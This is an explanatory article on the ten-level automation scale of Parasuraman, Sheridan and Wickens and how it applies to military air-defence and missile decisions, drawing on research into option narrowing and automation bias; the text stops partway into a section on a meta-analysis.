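# The Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens Levels of Automation in Military Decisions and Actions

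## The ten-level scale and what it measures

The levels of automation are a ten-step scale for describing how much of a decision a computer takes over from a person. Engineers and psychologists have applied it to autopilots, control rooms, data-analysis software and weapons. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens give the example of an air defence operator who must decide whether to shoot down an aircraft that may be hostile. The operator could decide alone, using a radar picture and a telephone. A computer could instead list the possible responses, recommend one, launch a missile unless the operator stops it within a few seconds, or launch first and report afterwards. Each of these arrangements has a number on the scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human.

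Most people now cite the ten levels as they appear in Table I of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens were psychologists who studied how people perform when working with machines, and Thomas Sheridan was a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They argued that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it, and can require new coordination. A designer should therefore judge a proposed level first by its effect on the operator's performance, and then by other criteria such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They advised against high levels for high-risk decisions, a category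 that includes shooting at an unidentified aircraft.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defined automation as a device or system that does all or part of a function that a human did or could do. The device need not learn or reason, so a thermostat qualifies. Because the definition includes devices that do only part of a function, automation can be measured on a scale.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work of an automated system into four functions. Information acquisition is sensing and recording data. A radar that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern does some of this, and a radar that locks on to whatever it detects does more. Information analysis is working out what the data mean, for example by projecting an aircraft's track a minute ahead or combining its speed, height and radio silence into one threat score. Decision and action selection is choosing what to do. Action implementation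 is doing it, which in air defence means turning the launcher, preparing the missile and firing.

A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The ten levels apply only to decision and action selection. For the other three functions, Parasuraman and colleagues described a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic with no fixed number of steps, so a phrase like "level 6 information analysis" has no agreed meaning. A system with a low level of decision automation can still be highly automated elsewhere. In a command post, for example, the radar might find and track aircraft unaided, software might score the threat each one poses, and the launcher might handle everything after one press of a button. If the operator gets no help in deciding what to do, the decision function is at level 1 even though the other functions are almost entirely automatic.

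### From undersea robots to Table I

The scale predates the 2000 paper and comes from research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control these vehicles remotely, particularly their mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine with its own sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and going further put their lives at risk. Nobody knew how to build robots that could replace them by doing unfamiliar jobs on the seabed unaided.

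Sheridan and his student William Verplank looked instead at arrangements in which the computer did part of the job. They favoured supervisory control, where a person gives tasks to a machine, watches it work and steps in when necessary. For example, the operator of one laboratory arm at MIT in those years could record a string of commands for taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, replay the string with one button, and take back control by pulling on the stick or pressing stop.

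The levels describe the range between manual control and full autonomy. Sheridan later explained, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2016), that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. They did not offer the levels as design guidance, though critics later faulted the scale for providing none.

Sheridan and Verplank's original table was much more detailed than the ten lines most readers know. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-page table with columns for the description of each level, what the human does and what the computer does, and arrows between the last two to show which step triggers which. Sheridan and Verplank built the levels from a few elementary acts: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party what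 happened. In a footnote they allowed for further combinations. The table's title limits it to decision making "for a single elemental decisive step". A mission, or even one night's defence of an airfield, contains many such steps.

In the 1978 table, only the human can request options, and only the computer can tell the other what it did. Johnson and colleagues infer from this that the human starts the activity and has a duty to watch over it. That suits an undersea arm, which stays idle until someone needs something picked up. It does not suit air defence, where the arrival of an aircraft, not the operator, starts the activity and determines its timing.

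The wording of the levels also changed between 1978 and 2000, and in places so did the meaning. Level 3 changed the most. In the older version, closely paraphrased in a presentation at the Ground System Architectures Workshop, GSAW (2020), the computer gives options at level 2, and at level 3 it also suggests one. In the 2000 table, the computer at level 3 "narrows the selection down to a few", a step that had no separate level in Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the single suggestion moves up to level 4. This made level 4 milder, since in 1978 the computer selected an action and the human chose whether to perform it, while in 2000 the computer only "suggests one alternative".

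Level 6 changed in the other direction. In the 1978 version, as reproduced by Johnson and colleagues, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the 2000 version it allows "a restricted time to veto". It is reasonable to promise plenty of time to someone guiding a slow mechanical arm along the seabed, but much harder to promise it to someone facing an incoming missile.

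Even level 1 differs between the 1978 and 2000 versions of the scale. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a study of how people and software can share the work of extracting information, summarises level 1 of the 1978 scale as the human doing the whole job up to the point where the computer carries out the decision. A machine had to do that last part because no one can move a robot's arm on the seabed by hand. In the 2000 version, the human makes all decisions and takes all actions.

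Later copies of the scale have changed its wording further. An air traffic article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, has the computer "prioritize" the alternatives at level 3, which would reorder them without removing any. Anyone who finds "level 3" in a specification or policy paper has to check which wording the writer used. The label "Sheridan and Verplank" doesn't identify the wording, because people use it for both the 1978 and 2000 versions.

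### The ten levels

The table below paraphrases the 2000 version.

| Level | What the computer does | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision | Thinks of the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses from the full list and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list down to a few options | Chooses from the short list and acts |
| 4 | Puts forward one option | Takes it or does something else, and acts |
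| 5 | Puts forward one option and carries it out after a yes | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces one option and carries it out when a time limit runs out | Vetoes it before the limit, or lets it happen |
| 7 | Acts without asking, then always reports | Reads the report |
| 8 | Acts without asking and reports on request | Asks, or never finds out |
| 9 | Acts without asking and reports only if its own rules call for it | Receives a report, or does not |
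| 10 | Decides everything, acts alone and ignores the operator | Nothing |

The original rows read like parts of one long sentence, and the exact meaning of some of them depends on the row before. At level 5 the computer carries out "that suggestion", which can only be the single suggestion of level 4, so a level 5 system makes a suggestion as a level 4 system does and then carries it out. Level 3 does not build on level 2 in this way, because a screen that shows a few options is no longer showing the complete set.

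Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's remark that people had taken the descriptions of the levels "more seriously than were expected". The levels entered military research partly through Sheridan's own work. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan wrote a report on network-centric warfare, the idea that armed forces gain combat power by linking their units through shared information. They listed choosing appropriate levels of automation among ten challenges for people who supervise networked systems.

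Researchers still use the scale to classify software. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers programs in which a person and a software agent take turns exploring data. The review found only five of the ten levels in use. In 20 of the 36 papers, the software worked at level 3, narrowing the full set of options to a few. At the highest level found, it acted by itself and then informed the user. These are office tools, so the counts don't measure how common each level is among weapons, but they show that level 3, which the 1978 table lacked, is a common way to build software.

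### Four questions in one number

The ten levels combine four questions: who comes up with the options, who chooses among them, whose consent the action needs, and who hears about it afterwards. The answers change at different levels, so the numbers 1 to 10 do not measure a single increasing quantity, even though the numbering gives that impression.

At level 1 the operator has to think of the options, and from level 2 upward the computer supplies them. It presents all of them at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At levels 3 and 4 the computer can therefore limit the choice, even though the operator still makes the decision.

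The computer starts to take over the choice at level 4. Up to level 3, the operator compares the options. At level 4, the computer compares them and picks one, although the operator can ignore it and do something else. From level 5 up, the computer either carries out its own choice or does nothing.

Below level 5, the operator performs the action, so the computer doesn't need consent. At level 5, the computer acts only if the operator explicitly approves. At level 6, it acts unless the operator objects, and at level 7 it no longer needs consent.

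Reporting becomes an issue only when the computer acts without the operator's consent, because an operator who has just approved a launch or watched a countdown end already knows about it. The computer always reports at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, decides whether to report at level 9, and acts without regard to the operator at level 10.

The steps between levels therefore differ in kind. Moving a weapon from level 7 to level 8 doesn't affect the launch, only whether the system always reports it afterward or does so only when asked. Moving it from level 5 to level 6 means that a missile can launch while the operator is looking at another screen, because the system no longer needs approval and fires unless the operator vetoes the launch in time.

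A fifth change occurs between levels 4 and 5. The operator carries out the action at level 4, and the computer carries it out at level 5. This change concerns action implementation, so strictly it does not belong on a scale for choosing. As a result, some ordinary designs do not match any row of Table I. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) presents a different set of ten levels, built by assigning each of four jobs (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to the human, the computer or both. In the arrangement called "rigid system", the computer generates the options, the human selects one, and the computer carries it out. An air defence operator works this way when he or she clicks on one of three launchers and leaves the firing to the computer. This design does not fit Table I because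 the computer there begins to execute only after it has reduced the options to one. The four functions of the 2000 paper solve the problem by classifying the design as level 3 for decision and action selection, with a high degree of automation in action implementation.

### One engagement at ten levels

A hypothetical case makes the levels easier to compare. An aircraft that is not answering radio calls is 60 kilometres from an air base and descending towards it. The six possible responses are to keep tracking it, radio another warning, ask a neighbouring unit to identify it, send two fighters that are already in the air, fire from the northern battery, or fire from the southern battery. At every level, radar and software have detected the aircraft and projected its course in the same way, so only the decision and what follows from it vary.

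1. The operator looks at the track, thinks of three or four of the six responses, and settles on the fighters. The operator then calls the pilots and gives the order.
2. The computer lists all six responses. The operator reads the list, picks the fighters and calls the pilots.
3. The computer shows three responses: the fighters, the northern battery and the southern battery. The operator picks one of the three and gives the order, and the further radio warning is no longer on the screen.
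4. The computer shows one response, which is to fire from the northern battery. The operator can give that order or can call the fighters instead.
5. The computer shows the same recommendation next to a button marked "approve". If the operator presses it the computer launches the missile, and if not, the missile stays where it is.
6. The computer announces that the northern battery will fire in 15 seconds and begins to count down. The operator can cancel the launch until the count reaches zero, and doing nothing has the same effect as agreeing.
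7. The computer fires and immediately puts a report on the screen. The operator learns which aircraft it fired at, and when, after the missile has gone.
8. The computer fires and stores a record. The operator finds out about the launch only by asking for it.
9. The computer fires and then applies a rule about which launches the operator needs to know of. If the rule classes this one as routine, the screen stays as it was.
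10. The computer determines whether to fire, when, and from which battery, and then fires. Nothing that the operator types or presses has any effect on it.

The missile, the target and the computer's reasoning can be identical at levels 5, 6 and 7. The levels differ in the operator's role in the few seconds before launch. At level 5 the missile launches only if the operator approves, at level 6 it launches unless the operator vetoes it, and at level 7 the operator has no part in the decision.

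Parasuraman and colleagues placed two real systems that do nearly the same job at different levels of the scale. A ground proximity warning system alerts pilots who are flying towards terrain and recommends one manoeuvre, pulling up. The researchers put it at level 4 because the pilot can ignore the warning and only the pilot can fly the manoeuvre. They put an automatic ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft at level 7. That system takes the controls and flies the aircraft clear if the pilot does not act.

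Although one could argue for level 6, the moment before the computer takes over is a chance for the pilot to pull up first, rather than a period for vetoing the computer's action. A pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn could not veto it anyway. Mistakes are also usually less serious than in the air defence example, because an unnecessary pull-up typically wastes a few seconds of flight, whereas an unnecessary missile launch can bring down an airliner.

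### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about weapons often use three phrases in place of the ten numbers. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot engage a target until a human acts. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon can engage by itself while a human watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the weapon engages and no human can intervene.

The operator is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at levels 8 to 10. Level 7 is harder to place. For a single shot, the operator is out of the loop, because the system's report comes too late to stop it. But over a night in which twenty aircraft approach, the report on the first shot may prompt the operator to switch the system off before the second, which is a form of supervision. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for a single step, which favours classing level 7 as out of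 the loop, but a commander who has to answer for the whole night may care more about the operator's chance to intervene between shots.

Being on the loop involves more than holding a veto. *Human control of AI systems* (2024) divides the supervisor's role into five steps: planning the task, teaching or programming the computer to do it, monitoring the automatic action, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. In air defence, people complete the first two steps before any aircraft appears, by deciding what the system may fire at and entering the settings. The level 6 veto is part of the fourth step, intervening, and is of little use without the third, monitoring, because an operator who has not been following the track must catch up before the countdown ends.

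Researchers who study operators define the loop differently. Kaber and Endsley consider operators out of the loop once they are removed from direct, real-time control, even if their task is to accept or reject what a computer does. Such operators, they write, are slower to notice changes, tend to trust the computer too much, lose track of the situation and lose the skill to take over by hand. In one of their cases, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a failing engine, so the crew did not notice the fault. The jet then fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. An operator at level 5 can therefore be in the loop in the military sense, because no missile launches without the operator's approval, but out of the loop in Kaber and Endsley's sense, because giving or refusing approval is the operator's only remaining task.

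## How the lower levels limit the operator's options

As Table I is worded, the computer first restricts the operator's options at level 3, where it narrows them to a few. In a real system, the operator can lose options at lower levels. A level 2 list contains only the actions that programmers built into the software, and at level 1 the screen may not show a fact that would have brought an option to mind. A level 4 computer, which recommends one option, can leave the operator with more to choose from than a level 3 computer, which offers a short list.

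The *option set* contains the courses of action that the operator can see and choose from when making a decision. It includes targets, weapons, timings and doing nothing. *Narrowing* means that the computer removes options from this set before the operator chooses.

The effect of narrowing the options depends partly on whether the operator can get round it. At levels 1 to 4 the operator carries out the action, so an option missing from the screen may still be available by other means. When the aircraft is descending towards the air base, the level 3 display leaves out a further radio warning, but an operator who thinks of it can still use the radio. With a missile already in flight, the operator may be able to redirect it only through the console, and then can't do so if the console doesn't offer that missile.

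### Level 1: an unaided choice from filtered information

At level 1 the operator thinks of the options, so the computer has no list to shorten. But the options the operator thinks of depend on the information on the screen, which software may have processed heavily before anyone saw it.

Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished between highlighting, which marks some items but leaves the rest visible, and filtering, which shows only the items the software has selected. With highlighting, the operator can still look at the original data. They described filtering as the more complex operation and noted that the two can affect human performance differently when the automation is unreliable.

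Suppose the aircraft approaching the air base has sent one garbled transponder reply that looks a little like a civilian code. A highlighting display draws a red box around the track and leaves the garbled reply in a corner of the screen. A filtering display discards the reply as unusable and shows the track, speed, height and threat score. An operator who sees the reply may think of telephoning civilian air traffic control, while one with the filtered display has little reason to and may consider only the fighters and the missiles. Both operators are working at level 1 because neither computer has advised them what to do.

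A filter can also remove an aircraft from the display entirely. If the software hides every track with a threat score below a threshold, the operator can't warn, follow or shoot at those aircraft, and may not know they are there. This could help a lot when there are many aircraft in the air, but the computer has then made a first selection of targets, even though the system's decision function is at level 1.

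Cummings and colleagues expected this kind of processing to increase as armed forces connect more sensors to their networks. They use the term data fusion for software that filters and groups raw information from different sources before displaying it. The simplest form might plot a trend in one variable, while in a more automated form a software agent summarises for the operator whatever it classes as relevant to the situation. A commander therefore learns little from a level 1 rating of a decision about how open the choice was, unless the rating comes with a separate description of the information functions.

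### Level 2: what a complete list leaves out

In Table I, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that the computer at level 2 offers "a complete set of decision/action alternatives". In the text of the same paper, they wrote that it provides "several options", which may not be all of them, and has no further say in the choice. They did not explain the difference.

Even a complete list of options includes only those the software can represent. A chess program can list every legal move because the rules of chess define them, but no rules define everything a commander can do about an unidentified aircraft. The list of six responses in the air base example is complete only because the example stipulates that there are six. A real commander could also move parked aircraft into shelters, switch off a radar to make the base harder to find, or ask a diplomat to call the aircraft's country of origin. Software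 that represents only weapons and targets would omit all of these options, even if it listed every pairing of the two.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, give an example from their work on cruise missiles. An operator choosing a missile for a new target may have heard from an intelligence agency that another target will probably appear soon. The operator could then have a reason to save the obvious missile and use a different one. Cummings and Guerlain argue that designers generally cannot program this kind of expectation into an algorithm. They add that an operator may know a missile's communications are deteriorating when the software has no record of it. In both cases the list on the screen may include every missile, but the software cannot represent the action of keeping one for later or the reason for it.

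Whether a system is at level 2 or level 3 therefore depends on which list its displayed options are compared with. A level 2 system that represents four responses shows the operator all four, while a level 3 system that represents twelve and removes seven shows five. The level 3 operator sees more options, even though only the level 3 computer has narrowed its list.

### Levels 3 and 4: short lists and suggestions

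At level 3 the software removes some of the options it represents, according to a rule that somebody wrote. The rule may remove options because they are impossible, as when a target is out of a missile's range, because orders forbid them, or only because they score badly. Table I puts all three in one row, although they affect the operator very differently. If the range calculation is right, the operator loses nothing when the software removes an impossible option. When it removes an option with a low score, the programmers' judgement about what makes a good response has replaced the operator's, and the operator may never learn that this happened.

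Designers also differ in whether they hide a removed option or show it greyed out. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, asked people to oversee a simulated delivery drone that ran into problems such as strong wind or a failing battery. Each time, six buttons appeared for actions such as flying higher or landing at once. Depending on their group, participants could press six, four, two or one of them, and the rest were grey. A grey button restricts the operator's action as much as a missing one, but the operator can see what the computer has ruled out, and could object to it or report it afterwards.

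At level 4 the operator can reject the computer's suggestion and choose something else, but neither the text of the 2000 paper nor Table I specifies where the other options come from. If the computer highlights one entry in a full list, the set of options stays the same. If it shows only the suggestion, the operator has to think of any alternative without help, as at level 1. In the air base example, the level 4 screen showed only the northern battery, so an operator who wanted the fighters had to remember them.

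A higher level therefore does not necessarily restrict the operator more. A level 4 operator who sees all six responses, with a mark beside the northern battery, has more options than a level 3 operator who can choose from only three. The recommendation may still pull the operator towards one response, an effect researchers have measured, but it does not remove any options.

### The Tactical Tomahawk design problem

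Cummings and Guerlain faced this choice in practice. The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that the US Navy can fire from about 1,000 miles away. For a new version, the Tactical Tomahawk, the Navy wanted commanders to be able to redirect missiles in flight and keep some circling until a target appeared. A typical new target would be a mobile anti-aircraft launcher, whose position nobody knows until it starts to transmit. The Navy thought it might launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. Nobody had ever redirected them in flight, so Cummings and Guerlain had no experienced operators to watch or interview.

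They divided the decision into two parts. The first is finding out which missiles could be sent at all, by checking details such as remaining fuel and warhead type. This is laborious but follows rules. The second is choosing the best of those missiles to send, and people can reasonably disagree about what "best" means. For example, diverting a missile from its planned target leaves that target standing, and a missile that can circle for another hour may be worth more later.

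Their display was a matrix with a row for each missile that could be redirected and a column for each target. The new target's column was red. A number in that column marked the missile as a candidate and gave the time left to decide on it. A blank cell meant that the missile could not be redirected to that target. Because the blanks filtered out missiles, the choice of missile was at level 3 in Table I. An excluded missile's row stayed on the display, so the operator could see that the missile existed but not why it had been excluded.

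Cummings and Guerlain then considered adding a ranking. A small circle beside each candidate showed how well it fitted the new target, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. The algorithm used time to impact, planners' priorities for the missile and the target, and how much longer the missile could loiter. Because one candidate had the darkest circle, the ranking worked as a level 4 recommendation, but every candidate kept its place in the matrix.

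They ran an experiment on paper to decide whether to include the circles. Of 70 engineering students at the University of Virginia, 64 passed a quiz on reading the matrix after about an hour and a half of training. Each student did two trials, one with circles and one without, and the order varied between students. In each trial, an experimenter described a situation aloud, a map of missiles and targets appeared at the front of the classroom, and the student circled a missile on a printed matrix while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch. For half of the students, the trial with circles included intelligence that the algorithm had not used and that made its top-ranked choice wrong.

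The students decided significantly faster with the ranking. Across all trials, it did not significantly affect their accuracy (p = .222). But students with the ranking did significantly worse when its top choice was wrong than when it was right (p = .024), even though they had information that should have led them to a different missile. Cummings and Guerlain wrote that this suggested a bias towards the computer's answer, though it did not establish cause and effect. For the next prototype, they planned to keep the filter and drop the ranking, so the operator would see all the candidates without a recommendation.

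This was a cautious decision for a weapon that nobody had yet operated, but the experiment provides evidence only against the ranking, not for the filter. Every student had the filter in both trials, and the experimenters did not test what happens when the software wrongly leaves a cell blank. The better argument for the filter is that a computer can check fuel and warheads, and a missile that cannot reach a target is unusable whatever intelligence the operator has about future targets. That argument weakens if programmers add criteria that require judgment, or if a poor fuel estimate excludes a missile that could just have reached the target.

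The published level numbers for this design are also inconsistent. Cummings and Guerlain put the filter at level 7, because the software selects the candidates by itself and then informs the operator. They put the operator's final choice at level 1 once the circles were gone. Cummings and colleagues put a related missile display with "low level filtering" at level 2, and another whose search algorithm narrows the possible solutions at level 3. The level depends on whether sorting the candidates counts as a separate decision. If it does, the computer makes that decision alone, which is level 7. If sorting is part of choosing a missile, the computer narrows the options and the human chooses, which is level 3. A level 3 system therefore contains a smaller decision that the operator has no part in.

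### What an omitted option costs

Some invented figures illustrate the difference between filtering and recommending. Suppose a filter keeps the best option in the short list 95% of the time, and the operator chooses it in 90% of those cases. The operator ends up with the best option in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases. Now suppose a different computer shows every option and recommends one, which is the best option 85% of the time. The operator accepts the recommendation in 98% of those cases, and chooses the best option in 40% of the cases where the recommendation is wrong. The operator now ends up with the best option in (0.85 × 0.98) + (0.15 × 0.40) = 89.3% of cases.

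| In 1,000 invented decisions | Filter (level 3) | Recommendation with full list (level 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer keeps or recommends the best option | 950 | 850 |
| Operator chooses it in those cases | 855 | 833 |
| Computer omits the best option or recommends another | 50 | 150 |
| Operator chooses the best option anyway | 0 | 60 |
| Total right | 855 | 893 |

The operator does better with the recommendation here, even though the computer that makes it is wrong three times as often as the one that filters the options. In the 50 cases where the filter has removed the best option, the operator cannot choose correctly. More training, more time or a better operator could therefore raise the number of correct choices from 855 to at most 950. An operator with the full list could in principle get all 1,000 right.

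With the recommendation, however, the operator is right in only 40% of the 150 cases where the computer is wrong. If those cases are rare but serious, such as airliners that look like bombers, the overall figure of 89.3% may be a poor measure of the system.

Which design is safer depends on how often the operator notices and corrects the computer's wrong recommendations. The two are equally safe when the operator corrects about 15% of them. Below that rate, the operator accepts so many bad recommendations that the filter's short list is safer.

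Designers can also combine a filter with a recommendation, as Cummings and Guerlain did when they put ranking circles on a filtered matrix. With the same invented figures, the combination is right in 87.3% of cases. Because the recommendation comes from the short list, it must be wrong whenever the filter has removed the best option. This happens in 50 of the 150 cases with a wrong recommendation, and the operator can correct only some of the other 100. Unless the shorter list also helps the operator judge the recommendation, adding the filter makes the level 4 system slightly worse.

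### When the full list is too long

Limiting what operators see is sometimes justified, because nobody can compare 128 missiles in the time it takes a mobile launcher to fire and drive away. Cummings and Guerlain thought that checking so many by hand would overwhelm a controller, so they automated that part first. In a later simulation that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators supervising 16 missiles performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well than operators supervising 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived slowly or quickly.

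People who have too much to look at also narrow the options themselves, and not always well. Cummings and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where operators received hundreds of alarms in a very short time. They concentrated on a few wrong explanations and ignored some information that did not fit. A fair comparison is between the computer's short list and the one a tired person would make in a hurry. In the invented example, the filter is worth having if an operator with the full list would find the best option less than 85.5% of the time.

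In preliminary tests of two displays for assigning missiles to missions, military users agreed that the one with detailed data caused too much work. But they felt that the graphical one, which used an algorithm to narrow the possible solutions, did not give them enough detail to understand the problem fully.

Experiments outside the military support narrowing more strongly. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people identify what was in distorted photographs. Software gave them a short list of possible answers. It built the lists by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses earlier cases with known answers to set how often the right answer will be in the list. In a strict version of the task, participants had to choose from the list. In a lenient version, the software encouraged this but allowed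 any answer. Participants were more accurate under the strict version, even though they were certain to fail whenever the list lacked the right answer.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) attribute the result to people's poor sense of when to leave the list. In the lenient version, participants sometimes found the right answer when the list lacked it, but more often they answered wrongly when the list contained it. Some of those mistakes would have happened under the strict version too, since people can also choose badly from a short list, so this count does not measure the harm done by leaving the list. The higher accuracy under the strict version is more direct evidence of that harm.

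Narrowing the options can also help with a series of decisions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which 1,600 people fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each turn the player put out the fire on one burning square. An AI agent scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and players could choose only squares that scored close enough to the best one. The researchers varied how close the score had to be, from allowing any burning square to allowing only the highest-scoring one.

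Players did best under a fairly tight limit, which let them choose only squares within roughly 0.1 of the top score. They did about 30% better than players without help and about 2% better than the AI playing alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI's rating of the squares, and the players' choices added a little more. The researchers call the game a toy task and do not claim that the result would hold in a real emergency.

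The drone experiment is less encouraging. Its 274 participants had up to seven seconds to choose, and those with only one working button were faster and more accurate than everyone else. But the experimenters had made sure that this button was always the right one, except in a final round in which every action led to a crash, so these participants only had to press it in time. Accuracy did not differ significantly in direct comparisons among people with two, four or six working buttons, although in a separate regression the six-button group was about 15 percentage points less accurate than the two-button group in the first round. The effect may have been weak partly because Faas and colleagues kept the wrong answers that people in an earlier study had chosen most often. Few people would have picked the other wrong answers anyway, so removing them saved little thought.

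People with a single working button also felt they had less autonomy, and the gap grew over the ten rounds. They found the task less meaningful than people with two or six buttons did. An operator on a long watch might pay less attention to such a console. However, the experiment was too short to show that, and motivation did not differ between the groups.

None of these tests covers the situation that most worried Cummings and Guerlain, in which the operator has information that the computer lacks. The people looking at photographs had no other source of information, and the AI agent in the fire game worked from the same map as the players. Straitouri and her co-authors allow for private knowledge in their mathematical model, and mention a disaster officer dealing with limited resources, but they gave their players no private knowledge. Restricting people to the list is likely to look best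 when they have no good reason to choose an option outside it.

Average accuracy also hides cases in which a person would have chosen correctly alone but errs because the computer has removed the right answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They assume that shortening the list of options never makes a person worse at finding the right answer, as long as that answer is still on the list. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the person would be right without help and the right answer is missing from the list.

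The researchers used data from the photograph study and an older set of unaided answers, and found some harm in every system that shortened the list at all. They also found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. The lists with the highest average accuracy exceeded the researchers' limit of one harmful case in 100. Their measure treats all mistakes as equally bad, which makes it unsuitable for air defence, where losing the option to send another radio warning could matter far more than losing the choice between two batteries.

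This definition lets a designer estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. The designer takes decisions that operators made without help, perhaps in exercises, runs the filter on the same cases, and counts how often it would have removed the operator's correct choice. In the invented example, if an operator with the full list is right 70% of the time, and the filter's omissions are unrelated to which cases the operator finds easy, the harm is 5% of 70%, or 3.5% of all decisions. The filter still raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to 85.5%. The harm would be higher, up to 5%, if the filter tended to fail in cases where operators know something extra.

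Such an estimate, like the guaranteed rate in conformal prediction, holds only if later cases resemble those in the sample. An opponent who learns which approaches the filter treats as harmless has a strong incentive to make later cases different.

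## What experiments show about operators who receive recommendations

Operators at levels 4 and 5 can reject the computer's suggestion, but the scale does not measure how often they do. In the Tactical Tomahawk experiment, students who had information the algorithm lacked still did worse when its top recommendation was wrong.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computer's output without looking for contrary evidence, or in spite of it. It leads to errors of commission, such as an air defence operator firing at an airliner because the computer recommends it, and errors of omission, such as missing a bomber because no alarm sounds. Most of the experiments below concern errors of commission. The researchers give people an aid that is sometimes wrong and count how many follow it.

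### Information compared with advice

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had one direct comparison to draw on when they wrote their 2000 paper. In Crocoll and Coury's *Status or Recommendation* (1990), participants identified aircraft in a simulated air defence task with the help of an imperfect aid. Some received status information about the aircraft, and others received a recommendation. The aid's errors impaired performance more among those who received recommendations. A likely reason is that people with status information still had to identify the aircraft themselves, which gave them a chance to notice information that did not fit.

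Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, made a similar comparison with 27 pilots, who flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. The aid was a smart icing system. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) were developing such a system, which detects ice by measuring how it changes the aircraft's performance and control in flight. Nine pilots flew without the aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond.

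Accurate information from either display helped the pilots. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than the pilots who had no aid. They did particularly badly with the command display and when they were unfamiliar with the icing condition. The command display was at level 4, because the pilots flew the aircraft themselves and could have ignored it. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite control movements, so a pilot who obeys the wrong command may make the problem worse.

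*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) came closest to testing the scale itself in a military setting. It used a "sensor-to-shooter" simulation, named after the chain of steps from detecting a target to firing at it. Eighteen participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units and chose which enemy to attack and which friendly unit should attack it.

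The aid came in four versions. The first gave facts such as the distances between units and left the comparison to the participant. The other three proposed pairings of a target with a friendly unit. One ranked every pairing from best to worst, one showed the best three, and one showed only the best. These three correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4, although level 2 is a plain list without a ranking. The researchers set the aid to be right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

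When the aid was right, participants decided significantly faster than without it. When the 80% reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell more with each of the three versions that proposed pairings than with the version that gave only facts. With the 60% reliable aid, errors in the facts reduced accuracy too.

The full ranked list misled people even though it removed no options, so narrowing the options cannot explain those mistakes. An operator who accepts the top recommendation without checking it makes the same mistake however long the list is. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations to give operators information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

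Automation that only highlights information can also mislead operators. In Bowden and colleagues' *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants in an air traffic simulation used highlighting that marked aircraft that might come into conflict, along with a more advanced form of automation. They were worse at detecting failures of the advanced automation when the highlighting failed as well, which suggests that they relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. Keeping unmarked aircraft on the screen helps little if the operator has stopped looking at them.

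*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation in an experiment on weapon release. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots made significantly more tracking errors under manual control than under either form of automation, but they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper recommends leaving the release to the pilot on grounds of performance alone. The result is evidence that the task keeps pilots alert, but not that they would hold fire if the computer had picked the wrong target.

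### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including those by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and her colleagues counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within one of the four functions or extended automation to a later function.

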